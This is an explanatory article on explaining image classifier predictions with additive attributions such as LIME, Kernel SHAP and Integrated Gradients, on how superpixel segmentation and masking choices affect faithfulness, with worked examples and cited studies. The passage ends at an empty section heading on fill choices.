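# The limits of additive attributions and superpixels for explaining image and video models

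## What an additive explanation of an image is

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a number, usually a probability, for each label in a fixed list. Most classifiers are neural networks with millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from those parameters why one photograph was labeled "goldfish" and another "lion". Additive explanations are a common substitute. They divide the picture into regions, give each region one score, and treat the model's output as the sum of the visible regions' scores. Developers use them to check whether a model relies on the object it labels or on something else in the picture, such as the road under a car.

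An explanation always addresses a single prediction, showing what in one image led a classifier to its predicted label. In a typical case from *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2024), ResNet50, a widely used image network, labels a photograph of a bird "indigo bunting" with a probability of 99.49%. An explanation should show which parts of the photograph account for that probability.

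A network of this kind commonly takes 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, as input. A video clip of 16 such frames contains 2,408,448. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) observed in *Why Should I Trust You?* that no user can be expected to follow an explanation in which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if the user can see every weight. The explanation therefore needs larger units than individual input values.

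### Masked copies and the surrogate

We can test whether the bird's head matters by covering it and running the model again. A masked copy is the image with some regions covered by a fill, such as black, a mean colour or a blur. If the image has d regions, a list z = (z₁, …, z_d) describes each masked copy, where zᵢ is 1 if region i is visible and 0 if it is covered. The model's output on that copy is f(z).

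The value of f(z) depends on the choice of fill. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, distinguish fixed replacement values, values sampled from the whole dataset, and values sampled to fit the part that remains visible. The last option makes the copies more realistic but needs a more complex and error-prone estimate, so fixed values are common in practice.

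Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the general form of an additive explanation:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_d z_d = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ

Here g is the surrogate, a simple model that imitates f on masked copies. The constant φ₀ represents the output when nothing is visible, and φᵢ is the score of region i. The scores make up the additive attribution. This form makes the strong assumption that uncovering region i adds φᵢ regardless of which other regions are visible. It has no term for an interaction, where the joint effect of several regions differs from the sum of their separate effects.

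Giving every pixel its own zᵢ works poorly, partly because hiding a single pixel barely changes the output. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, noted that a good classifier can usually make up for a small missing patch from its surroundings. Hiding many pixels independently creates speckle, which can change the output substantially for reasons unrelated to the picture's content. The number of possible masks is also a problem. With d units there are 2^d masks, and for the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image that number has 15,105 digits. The 84 regions into which Rashid and colleagues divide the bunting photograph still allow about 2 × 10²⁵ masks, far too many to run, but a regression on a sample of them has only 85 unknowns to estimate.

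### The LIME procedure

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which needs only the classifier's outputs. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the default settings of the image version.

LIME first segments the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar colour, using the quickshift algorithm by default. It then makes masked copies of the image (1,000 by default). In each copy, it hides each superpixel independently with probability 1/2 by filling it with its own mean colour. It runs the classifier on each copy i and records the output yᵢ for the label being explained.

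Next comes a weight for each copy, since a copy that resembles the original should count for more:

πᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ² / 2ν²), with Dᵢ = 1 − √(share of regions visible) and ν = 0.25

Under these defaults, a copy with 90% of its regions visible has a weight of about 0.98, one with 50% visible about 0.50, and one with 10% visible about 0.02. The weight depends only on how many regions are visible, not on which ones.

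The last step fits the surrogate by weighted least squares. LIME chooses the scores that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − φ₀ − Σⱼ φⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ φⱼ²

where zᵢⱼ records whether region j is visible in copy i. The first part penalises disagreement between surrogate and model. The second, a ridge term with λ = 1 by default, discourages large scores, and Garreau and Mardaoui neglect it in their analysis because its influence is small when copies far outnumber regions. Without it the solution has a closed form, φ = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ZᵀWy, where Z holds the masks (with a column of ones for φ₀), W the weights and y the outputs.

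The 2016 original instead drew the number of visible regions at random before drawing the regions themselves, and in place of the ridge term it set a hard limit K on how many regions could receive a nonzero score. Both versions show the user either the regions with the highest positive scores, usually five, or a heat map of all the scores. The user chooses how many regions to highlight, and Rashid and colleagues point out that LIME offers no rule for this choice.

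A constructed example shows the procedure succeeding. Suppose an image has three regions and the model's output on masked copies happens to be f = 0.1 + 0.5z₁ + 0.3z₂ + 0.05z₃. There are eight possible copies:

| Visible regions | Output f |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.15 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.90 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.65 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.45 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.95 |

The right-hand column is enough to recover the formula. Uncovering region 1 raises the output by 0.5 whichever other regions are visible: from 0.10 to 0.60, from 0.40 to 0.90, from 0.15 to 0.65, and from 0.45 to 0.95. Regions 2 and 3 also each add a fixed amount. Least squares without the ridge term therefore fits the outputs exactly, with φ₀ = 0.1 and scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.05, under any positive weights. It would return the same values from the first four rows alone.

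Garreau and Mardaoui proved a more general version of this. If a model is a weighted sum of pixel values, then with enough masked copies, LIME's score for a region approaches the sum of each pixel's weight times its original value minus its fill value, taken over the pixels in the region. This score is correct for the chosen fill. A black region covered with a black fill therefore scores zero, however large the model's weights are there, because covering it changes nothing.

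### Shapley values and completeness

Real classifiers are not sums, and once a region's effect depends on what else is visible, somebody has to decide which effect to report. Lundberg and Lee took their answer from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had proposed in 1953 a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Reveal the regions one at a time, in some order, and note how much the output changes when region i appears. The Shapley value of region i is the average of that change over all d! orders:

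φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum is over every set S of regions that excludes i, and f(S) is the model's output when only the regions in S are visible. The fraction is the share of orderings of the regions in which exactly those in S come before i.

In any one order the successive changes lead from the empty input to the full one, so they add up to the difference between the two outputs. Their averages must do the same:

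φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(full input) − f(empty input)

This property is called completeness. In the constructed example, the scores sum to 0.85, which is 0.95 − 0.10. Many reasonable scores lack completeness. For example, RISE (Petsiuk and colleagues) scores a pixel by the average output over the masked copies in which the pixel is visible. If every mask is equally likely, the three regions above score 0.775, 0.675 and 0.55. These scores rank the regions correctly, but they sum to 2.0 instead of 0.85.

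Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given way of hiding regions, Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. Local accuracy means that the surrogate matches the model on the full input. The second property is that a feature absent from the original input scores zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a region's contribution rises or stays the same whichever other regions are visible, the region's score does not fall. LIME's default weights, which Ribeiro and colleagues chose by judgement, do not guarantee local accuracy or consistency. The theorem does not specify what should replace a hidden region. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the definition of a hidden feature is often the most consequential choice in the calculation.

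The other difficulty is cost. An exact Shapley value needs the output for all 2^d masks, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, which already means a million model runs. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, gets at the values through LIME's own regression. It drops the ridge term and replaces LIME's weights with

π(z) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ]

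where s is the number of visible regions and C(d, s) the number of ways to choose them. LIME's weight falls steadily as more of the image disappears. This one is high at both ends and lowest in the middle: with 84 regions, a copy that shows a single region has a weight of 1/84, and so has a copy that hides a single region, while a half-covered copy has about 3 × 10⁻²⁶. For the empty and the full input the formula gives infinity, which in practice turns into two exact constraints: φ₀ must equal the output for the empty input, and the scores must satisfy completeness. Fitted to all 2^d masks, the regression returns exactly the Shapley values. Fitted to a sample, it returns estimates.

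### Integrated Gradients

A different route to additive scores uses no masked copies at all. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline image x′, typically black, and fade the real image x in along a straight line. At each point the gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel value. Integrated Gradients adds up these responses:

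IGᵤ = (xᵤ − x′ᵤ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵤ dα

The pixel scores sum to f(x) − f(x′) by the fundamental theorem of calculus, so completeness holds. Setting φ₀ = f(x′) makes the result an additive attribution like the others. Adding up the pixel scores inside each region gives region scores with the same total. But the calculation does not fit the sum to partly covered images, so the sum is guaranteed to match the model's output only for the full image x and the baseline x′.

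Unlike LIME and Kernel SHAP, the method needs access to gradients, but it takes little compute. Sundararajan and colleagues report 20 to 300 gradient calls per image, whereas a single Shapley ordering of the pixels in a 100 × 100 image takes 10,000 model runs.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of zero and an input of x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3. Integrated Gradients credits the whole output to x₁, the smaller value, while the Shapley value credits half to each variable. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either "somewhat subjective". On real images, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) compared LIME's five top-scoring superpixels with the five that had the highest summed Integrated Gradients. They measured agreement as the number of superpixels in both lists divided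 by the number in either. Agreement was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer on tiny images. For InceptionV3, a large network, on ordinary photographs, it was 0.35, which means the lists shared about half of their superpixels. A random choice would give roughly 0.05.

### Faithfulness and readability

All these scores should be both faithful and readable. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model does, and readability is how well a person can understand and use it. These goals can conflict, so Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to trade the surrogate's error against its complexity. They also conceded that region scores cannot explain some behaviour, such as a model labelling sepia-toned photographs "retro", because no region is responsible for the label.

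An explanation that looks right to a person may still misrepresent what the model relied on, so testing its faithfulness requires a comparison with the model itself. Petsiuk and colleagues objected to grading explanations against boxes that people draw around the object. If a model relies on the road to recognise a car, an explanation that correctly highlights the road will score badly against a box around the car.

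The most direct comparison is R², the share of the variation in the model's output over masked copies that the surrogate reproduces:

R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − g(zᵢ))² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the mean output. A value of 1 means that the surrogate matches every copy, as in the three-region example. At 0 it does no better than guessing the mean each time, and below 0 it does worse.

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed another pair of measures. The insertion score starts from an empty input, adds pixels or regions in descending order of attribution, and takes the area under the curve of the model's output against the fraction added. The deletion score is the corresponding area when the same units are removed from the full input in the same order. If the output is a probability, both scores lie between 0 and 1. A faithful ranking should have a high insertion score and a low deletion score. Both scores also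 depend on the fill. On a plain canvas, the model may classify an inserted oval patch as a balloon, so Petsiuk and colleagues started insertion from a blurred image. For deletion, they used a constant colour. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), some studies end the curve after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, and areas from different stopping points are not comparable.

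In the constructed example, adding regions 1, 2 and 3 in that order raises the output from 0.10 to 0.60, 0.90 and then 0.95, which gives an insertion score of 0.675. Removing them in the same order gives a deletion score of 0.375. Reversing the ranking swaps the two numbers. Both metrics depend only on the order of the regions, whereas R² depends on the sizes of the regions' scores. Doubling all three regions' scores without changing φ₀ lowers R² from 1 to about −2.1 but doesn't change insertion or deletion.

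## Dividing the image into superpixels

LIME and Kernel SHAP score regions that a separate segmentation program has drawn beforehand. That program uses the colours of the pixels and never runs the classifier, so the regions may not match the parts of the image that the classifier uses.

### How SLIC and Quickshift draw regions

The usual algorithms are Quickshift, which is LIME's default, and SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering). Both represent each pixel by five numbers, three for its colour and two for its position, so two pixels have similar numbers if they look alike and lie near each other in the image.

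Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, describe SLIC's steps. The user asks for k superpixels. In an image of N pixels, SLIC places k centres on a regular grid with spacing S = √(N/k), then nudges each centre to the flattest spot in the surrounding 3 × 3 pixels so that it doesn't start on an edge. Each pixel joins the centre with the smallest distance

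D = √( d_c² + (d_s / S)² m² )

where d_c is the difference in colour, d_s the distance in pixels, and m a setting for compactness. SLIC then moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels and repeats the assignment until the centres barely move. Leftover fragments join a nearby superpixel. Because each centre only competes for pixels within a window of 2S × 2S, the running time doesn't depend on k.

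Raising m changes the superpixels from ragged regions that follow colour edges to something close to a grid. In a constructed example, a 224 × 224 image is divided into 49 superpixels, so S = 32. A pixel lies 8 pixels from centre A with a colour difference of 20, and 24 pixels from centre B with a colour difference of 5. With m = 10, its combined distances to A and B are 20.2 and 9.0, so it joins B, which is farther away but closer in colour. With m = 40, the distances are 22.4 and 30.4, so it joins A.

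Quickshift has no setting for the number of superpixels. It estimates the density of pixels around each point in the five-dimensional space, links each pixel to the nearest one in a denser spot, and cuts links longer than a set maximum. Pixels that remain connected form a superpixel. The maximum length and the width of the density estimate affect the number of superpixels indirectly. Garreau and Mardaoui counted an average of about 60 superpixels per image on ordinary photographs.

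### What one score per region hides

A region in the 49-superpixel example holds about 1,000 pixels, and the map shows the same score for all of them. If the region contains a bird's beak and some sky, the reader cannot tell whether the score is due to the beak or the sky.

Superpixels often cover parts of more than one object, because colour is an unreliable guide to where objects end. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) lists the cases where Quickshift does badly: overlapping objects, noisy images, and patterns such as zebra stripes, whose sharp edges interfere with the construction of regions. In one of the paper's skin photographs, a lesion of varying colour shared a superpixel with the healthy skin beside it.

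The score itself can also mislead. Garreau and Mardaoui extended their result on weighted sums of pixels to smooth models by replacing the model with a linear approximation. Each pixel's weight in that approximation is its gradient, averaged along the straight path between the completely filled image and the original. Integrated Gradients uses the same average, so the score of region j becomes

φⱼ ≈ Σ IGᵤ, summed over the pixels u in region j

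with the filled image as the baseline. A LIME coefficient therefore resembles the region's total of Integrated Gradients.

The resemblance weakens as networks grow. On small images, the overlap between the two methods' top-five lists was 0.81, 0.75 and 0.71 for networks of 4, 8 and 12 layers. On photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2 and 0.42 for DenseNet121, both standard image networks. The coefficients differed considerably even where the lists agreed. A random forest's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero everywhere and the relation fails.

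Where it does hold, evidence for and against the label cancels inside a region. Here is a constructed example with two regions of 600 pixels each:

| Region | Contents | Contribution per pixel | Total | Region score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 pixels of beak | +0.005 | +0.30 | +0.03 |
| | 540 pixels of branch | −0.0005 | −0.27 | |
| B | 600 pixels of plain plumage | +0.0001 | +0.06 | +0.06 |

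LIME ranks the plumage above the region containing the beak, although the beak contributes five times as much as all the plumage. The model in this example is a pure sum, so the surrogate matches its output exactly on every masked copy. R² is therefore 1, and nobody could detect the fault from it.

A small cue can also score lower because a border between regions runs through it. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is bright enough and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one region, that region scores 1. If it spans p regions and LIME weights all masked copies about equally, each of those regions scores roughly 1/2^(p−1), which is 0.5 for two regions and 0.125 for four. This is because the detector outputs 1 only when all p regions are visible, and when one is visible, the others are all visible with probability 1/2^(p−1). How the shape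 is divided among the regions doesn't affect the score, so it halves even if only a sliver of the shape crosses into a second region.

A region that already matches its fill gets a score near zero. This is common in LIME, which by default fills each hidden superpixel with its mean colour. Superpixels group pixels of similar colour, so the fill may barely change them. A uniformly blue patch of sky, for instance, stays blue in every masked copy.

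Suppose the borders are right and the score is accurate. The map still doesn't tell the reader whether colour, texture, shape or position mattered, because covering a region removes its colour, texture and outline all at once. Hryniewska and colleagues edited a photograph of a skin lesion that a network had labelled "melanocytic nevi" with a probability of 54.79%. When they changed the lesion's colour, the network switched to "benign keratosis-like" at 99.80%. When they enlarged the lesion instead, the top label became melanoma at 52.86%. A high score on the lesion would be compatible with either sensitivity. (This network was right only 64.6% of the time across seven classes, so its behaviour may not be typical of better ones.)

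### The coarse grid of Grad-CAM

Some methods reach the same limit without a segmentation program. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works on the last convolutional layer of a network. This layer holds a stack of small feature maps Aᵏ that still follow the layout of the picture. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each map to get a weight αₖ, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

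L = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ )

The result is only as fine as the feature maps. These have 14 × 14 cells in the older networks VGG and AlexNet, and 7 × 7 in ResNet-50 with a 224 × 224 input. Each cell covers 256 or 1,024 pixels, so a 7 × 7 map is about as coarse as a division into 49 superpixels.

The coarseness of Grad-CAM's heat maps is easy to overlook because the published maps look smooth. As *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) describes, bilinear interpolation enlarges the small map to the size of the image, which smooths the cells without adding detail. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledged that their map shows where the cat is but leaves it unclear why the network chose "tiger cat", so they multiplied it by a pixel-level gradient map to bring out the stripes and pointed ears. Grad-CAM also discards evidence against the label by setting negative values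 to zero, whereas LIME shows that evidence in regions where it outweighs the evidence for the label.

### How much the choice of regions matters

Schallner and colleagues made an early comparison of segmentation programs for LIME in 2019. They trained a ResNet50 to detect malaria parasites in blood cells and ran LIME on 85 infected cells that the network had classified correctly. They then measured the overlap between LIME's top region and the area a person had marked, dividing the shared area by the combined area. The average overlap was 0.52 for default Quickshift, 0.89 for a tuned Quickshift, 0.96 for SLIC and 0.98 for Compact-Watershed.

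Every method except default Quickshift had been tuned to maximise this overlap, so the ranking doesn't mean much. The jump from 0.52 to 0.89 for a single algorithm is more informative. The overlap also compares the map with a person's judgement rather than with the network.

*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) tested maps against the models themselves, using more than 300 combinations of segmentation, mask sampling and scoring formula on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. Its measure amounts to the insertion score minus the deletion score. With LIME's formula, the average was 15.0% for a 7 × 7 grid and 17.4% for 49 SLIC superpixels. With the formulas of Kernel SHAP, RISE and a fourth method on the same superpixels, the average stayed between 17.1% and 18.0%. On photographs, following colour edges therefore improved the result more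 than changing the formula did.

In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on 320,000 of the 400,000 greyscale scans in RVL-CDIP, which cover 16 categories of document. They used LIME to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look similar and which the network often confused. For each explanation, they ran LIME on between 100 and 8,000 masked copies of the image, with the masked superpixels filled in black and no ridge penalty.

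Besides Quickshift and SLIC, they tried the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text, a plain 4 × 4 grid, and text boxes combined with grid cells for the rest of the page. They repeated LIME with fresh random masks and computed the rank correlation between the runs' scores, where 1 means that every run ranks the regions identically. The averages were:

| Regions | Rank correlation between runs | R² | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
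|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes + 1 background region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes + 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes + 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
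| Text boxes + 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
| Text boxes + 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Quickshift did worst. Its deletion and insertion scores differ by only 0.007, and they would be equal on average if the regions came in random order, so its ranking was hardly better than chance. Its deletion score is low, which is normally a good sign, but probably only because the network's confidence collapses once any few black patches cover the image.

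Much of the text boxes' gain in stability comes from having fewer regions to score. Telnoff and colleagues credit the results to regions that match the structure of the document, but that is only part of the explanation. The most stable regions were the 16 cells of the plain grid, which ignore the text, and stability fell steadily as finer grids added regions. From 10 × 10 cells upwards, the combined version was less stable than SLIC.

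Matching the text seems to matter more for insertion and deletion, where the boxes clearly beat the plain grid. But the boxes leave out the paper between them. Adding that background as a single region cut insertion from 0.764 to 0.179 and raised deletion from 0.031 to 0.359, which is worse than a random order. The version with the background also had the highest R² in the table, so a surrogate can fit comparatively well and still rank the regions badly.

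### The shortcut that superpixels hid

Many RVL-CDIP pages carry an identification code that differs by category. A classifier can use this code as a shortcut, predicting the label without using what it is meant to read. Telnoff and colleagues cite earlier work which found that networks rely on these codes for 25% to 50% of their predictions, and that standard LIME maps don't show this reliance.

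Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents by hand. When LIME used text boxes as regions, it ranked the code as the most important region in 15 of them. When it used SLIC superpixels, the code reached the top five in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, the code's average rank was about 39 and its worst was 71, so a reader who looked only at the top regions of the SLIC maps would have missed it.

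They attribute this to the size of the superpixels, which merge the small code with the paper around it. Garreau and Mardaoui's shape detector suggests another cause. On some pages, SLIC split the code across several superpixels, and if the network needs the whole code, each piece gets only a fraction of the credit.

Telnoff and colleagues picked the 15 documents because the code ranked first in the text-box maps, and they didn't report testing whether covering only the code in each one changed the prediction. So the evidence that networks use these codes comes from the earlier work. Still, that work makes the text-box maps much more believable than the other maps.

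### Other ways to define the regions

The simplest remedy is to let a person draw the regions. In LIMEcraft, the user outlines an object or uploads a prepared mask, and the program subdivides the inside and the outside separately, so that no region crosses the outline. The user can also give a small cue its own region. The tool also lets the user recolour, reshape, move or delete the outlined part and compare the predictions. Hryniewska and colleagues used this to separate the effect of colour from that of size in the skin lesion.

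Twenty people who tried it rated it above LIME on every question and particularly liked choosing their own regions. They disagreed on whether the edits made a model's weaknesses easier to find. The main drawback, which Hryniewska and colleagues acknowledge, is that people don't outline regions they don't expect to matter. This is a serious limitation when the goal is to find an unknown shortcut.

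*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) introduces DSEG-LIME, which divides the image using SAM (Segment Anything), a segmentation model trained on a large image collection to outline objects and their parts. DSEG-LIME drops segments under 500 pixels, arranges the rest in a tree with parts below wholes, and uses the top level as regions. It assigns any uncovered pixels to the nearest segment. The user can then refine the regions during the explanation by dividing the highest-scoring objects into their parts.

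Knab and colleagues compared DSEG with four conventional segmentation programs on 100 ImageNet photographs, tuning the others to give a similar number of regions (about 21). Hiding the regions that LIME highlighted changed the predicted label in 72 photographs with DSEG, 39 with SLIC and 33 with Quickshift. Some of that advantage may come from DSEG's highlighted regions being larger, since they covered 17% of the image, compared with 15% for SLIC and 12% for Quickshift. When regions were removed one at a time, DSEG did worse than SLIC with standard LIME (1.12 against 0.81, where lower is better) but better with three LIME variants. DSEG took 28.5 seconds per image, and SLIC took 16.1.

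Eighty-seven people rated how much sense the maps made to them. DSEG's maps averaged 4.16 out of 5, and no other program scored above 3.25. These ratings don't measure faithfulness.

DSEG mostly avoids regions that straddle objects, but it does not address cancellation inside an object. It can also make a small cue harder to find, because a patch of 500 pixels, about 22 × 22, can hold a logo or a short code. Knab and colleagues also warn that conventional segmentation may work better where recognising the relevant parts takes specialist knowledge.

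Neither of these methods separates texture from outline at the same spot. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) does this by scoring wavelet coefficients instead of patches of pixels. A wavelet transform rewrites an image as a set of small patterns, each with a position, a scale and an orientation. It uses one filter to keep the fine detail and another to keep the smooth remainder. It then halves the resolution of the remainder and repeats the process on it. The transform W loses no information, so its inverse W⁻¹ rebuilds the image from the coefficients z.

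Integrated Gradients then works as before, with coefficients in place of pixels:

IG = (z − z₀) × ∫₀¹ ∂f( W⁻¹(z₀ + α(z − z₀)) ) / ∂z dα

where z₀ is the baseline, typically zero. Several scores now refer to the same place. In a photograph of an elephant, the map separately marks the fine texture, the contours and the coarse edges of the trunk and ears. Adding up the scores at each scale also gives a summary of what a network relies on. Over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a standard ResNet relied more on fine scales than versions trained to resist adversarial changes, which agrees with earlier studies that filtered the images directly.

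On another network, EfficientNet, the wavelet version scored 0.447 on insertion and 0.049 on deletion. Pixel-level Integrated Gradients scored 0.113 on both, and Grad-CAM scored 0.364 and 0.303. The main comparison covers only gradient methods, so it doesn't show how wavelets would compare with LIME using good regions. The method also needs access to gradients. An earlier version in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision* (2023) avoids this by hiding groups of coefficients and rebuilding the image to make masked copies, but it requires running the model many times. Both versions produce a map for each scale, and the reader has to know what the scales mean. A wavelet score doesn't identify an object, and it doesn't separate colour from brightness unless the transform treats them separately.

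### Choosing regions for a question

The regions limit what a map can show, so it makes sense to decide what question the map should answer before choosing them. If a developer wants to know whether a classifier used the animal or the background, outlines from a segmentation model are enough. For a page of text, text boxes are a good start, but the rest of the page needs regions too. Otherwise, a stamp or ruled line that the text-detection software doesn't recognise as text will never receive a score.

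If the developer already suspects that the model relies on a particular cue, such as a code, a watermark or hair on a skin photograph, that cue should have its own region. Covering only that region and running the model again is also worthwhile, since it takes one extra run and doesn't depend on the surrogate. Wavelet coefficients are better units than superpixels for testing texture or fine detail, and changing the colour and looking at the output is a more direct test of colour.

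Dividing the image is harder when there is no suspected cue. Relying on one segmentation is risky because a cue that lies across a border can drop far down the ranking. Running LIME with two segmentations whose borders differ, such as SLIC and a grid, gives a rough check, and places that score high in only one of the maps deserve a closer look. Splitting a region in two can also reveal contributions that cancel out. In the constructed example, separating the beak from the branch would turn a score of +0.03 into +0.30 and −0.27.

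## Choosing the number of regions and masked copies

Dividing an image into smaller regions, such as 200 SLIC superpixels instead of 49, can make a coarse map finer. It also changes what the masked copies look like, and LIME estimates the regions' effects only from those copies.

### Why random masked copies look alike

LIME shows each region with probability 1/2. With k regions, a copy therefore shows k/2 of them on average, with a standard deviation of √k/2. For 200 regions that is 100 ± 7. The deviation grows more slowly than k, so finer regions make the copies more alike:

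| Regions | Visible regions in a copy | Chance that a copy shows at least 80% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 ± 2.2 | 1 in 170 |
| 50 | 25 ± 3.5 | 1 in 84,000 |
| 200 | 100 ± 7.1 | 1 in 6 × 10¹⁷ |

LIME is supposed to describe the model's behaviour near the original image. With 20 regions, about six of the default 1,000 masked copies show at least 80% of the picture. With 200 regions, all but two or three copies show between 79 and 121 regions, and none closely resembles the original. LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, but this has no effect when none do.

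When each region is hidden with probability one half, using more regions makes it rarer for a copy to show most of an object. This does no harm if the model is a pure sum, because each visible region adds the same amount whichever others are hidden. It matters when the model stops recognising the object once half of it is gone. Suppose an object fills a fifth of the picture, and the model outputs 1 if at least 80% of the object is visible and 0 otherwise. If we cut the picture into 50 equal regions, 10 of them cover the object, and about 55 of 1,000 random copies show at least the required 8. If we cut it into 200, 40 regions cover the object, and only about 1 copy in 11,000 shows at least the required 32. A run of 1,000 copies will most likely contain none, in which case every output and every score is 0.

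More masked copies would not fix the finer map. Even with unlimited copies of equal weight, each object region scores 0.0001 in the fine version, compared with 0.07 in the coarse one. LIME measures what a region adds when about half the picture is missing, and in this example a fine object region adds almost nothing under that condition.

### The hyena that faded

Rashid and colleagues observed this flattening in 2024 on a photograph that a network had labelled "hyena" with a probability of 99.46%. They divided the photograph into 50, 100, 150 and 200 superpixels, made 1,000 masked copies each time with the mean-colour fill, and averaged ten runs. They measured range coverage and the coefficient of variation. Range coverage is the gap between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the outputs, divided by the output for the original image. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of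 the region scores divided by their mean, so it is near zero when all regions score about the same.

Both fell as the number of superpixels rose. With 50, the map highlighted part of the picture, but with 200, the outputs lay in a narrow band and the map had little contrast. In the same comparison on 150 ImageNet photographs, this didn't happen to every image, but the maps tended to be flat where range coverage was low. Range coverage is worth computing because it needs no extra model runs, and a value close to zero means the surrogate has almost no variation in the outputs to fit.

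The remedy they proposed is stratified sampling. For each copy, the program first draws a number q uniformly between 0 and 1, then shows each region with probability q. Every count of visible regions from 0 to k is now equally likely. To avoid changing what LIME estimates, they multiply each copy's usual weight by a correction,

adj(i) = (k + 1) × C(k, i) / 2ᵏ

where i is the number of visible regions. This is the probability of the count under LIME's original sampling divided by its probability under the new sampling. On the hyena, the outputs now covered a wide range, and the maps marked the same spot with all four segmentations. Across the 150 photographs, range coverage improved and R² was higher on average. Where ordinary LIME already had enough variation, the two methods gave similar maps.

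The correction undoes much of this. With 200 regions, it multiplies the weight of a copy with 100 visible regions by 11.3 and that of a copy with 160 by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the program draws copies close to the original but gives them almost no weight. After the correction, 1,000 stratified copies have an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², of about 125, for a regression with 201 unknowns. A regression with so little data can produce contrast and a high R² by fitting noise. The stable location of the hyena's bright spot is better evidence than either the contrast or the R², because noise would not repeatedly produce a bright spot in the same place.

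As the number of copies grows, the corrected regression approaches the same scores as ordinary LIME. In the constructed example, those scores would still be 0.0001 per region. Rashid and colleagues mention, but didn't test, weighting all counts equally. Equal weighting would bring the scores the regression approaches closer to Shapley values, which average a region's effect over all values of q.

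Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, attributed LIME's instability to the weights it gives the masked copies. They explained 100 ImageNet photographs ten times each with different random seeds and compared the lists of the top 20 superpixels. Even with more than 2,000 copies, the Jaccard index was about 0.4, so two lists shared about 11 of their 20 entries. The R² of LIME's linear model was close to zero with 2,048 copies.

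These results may not apply to LIME as people usually run it. The analysis in *GLIME* weights each masked copy by exp(−h/σ²), where h is the number of hidden regions and σ = 0.25. With 20 regions, a copy with 10 hidden has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰ under this formula, but 0.50 under the one that Garreau and Mardaoui describe. On documents, Telnoff and colleagues found R² values between 0.2 and 0.6.

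One alternative that Tan and colleagues propose samples copies close to the original directly, by showing each region with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)). At σ = 1, this probability is a reasonable 73%. At σ = 0.25, the method would hide only about one region in nine million, so nearly every copy would be identical to the original and stable scores would mean little. Another alternative adds random noise to the image instead of hiding regions. It needs no fill, but it measures the response to small changes, which can differ a lot from the effect of removing a region.

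Masked copies that stay close to the original can also give misleading scores. If a bird's head and wing are each enough for the label, hiding either one alone changes nothing, so a sample of nearly complete copies would give both a score of zero. No single level of masking suits every model, so the choice of level partly determines what the map measures.

### What to paint over a hidden region

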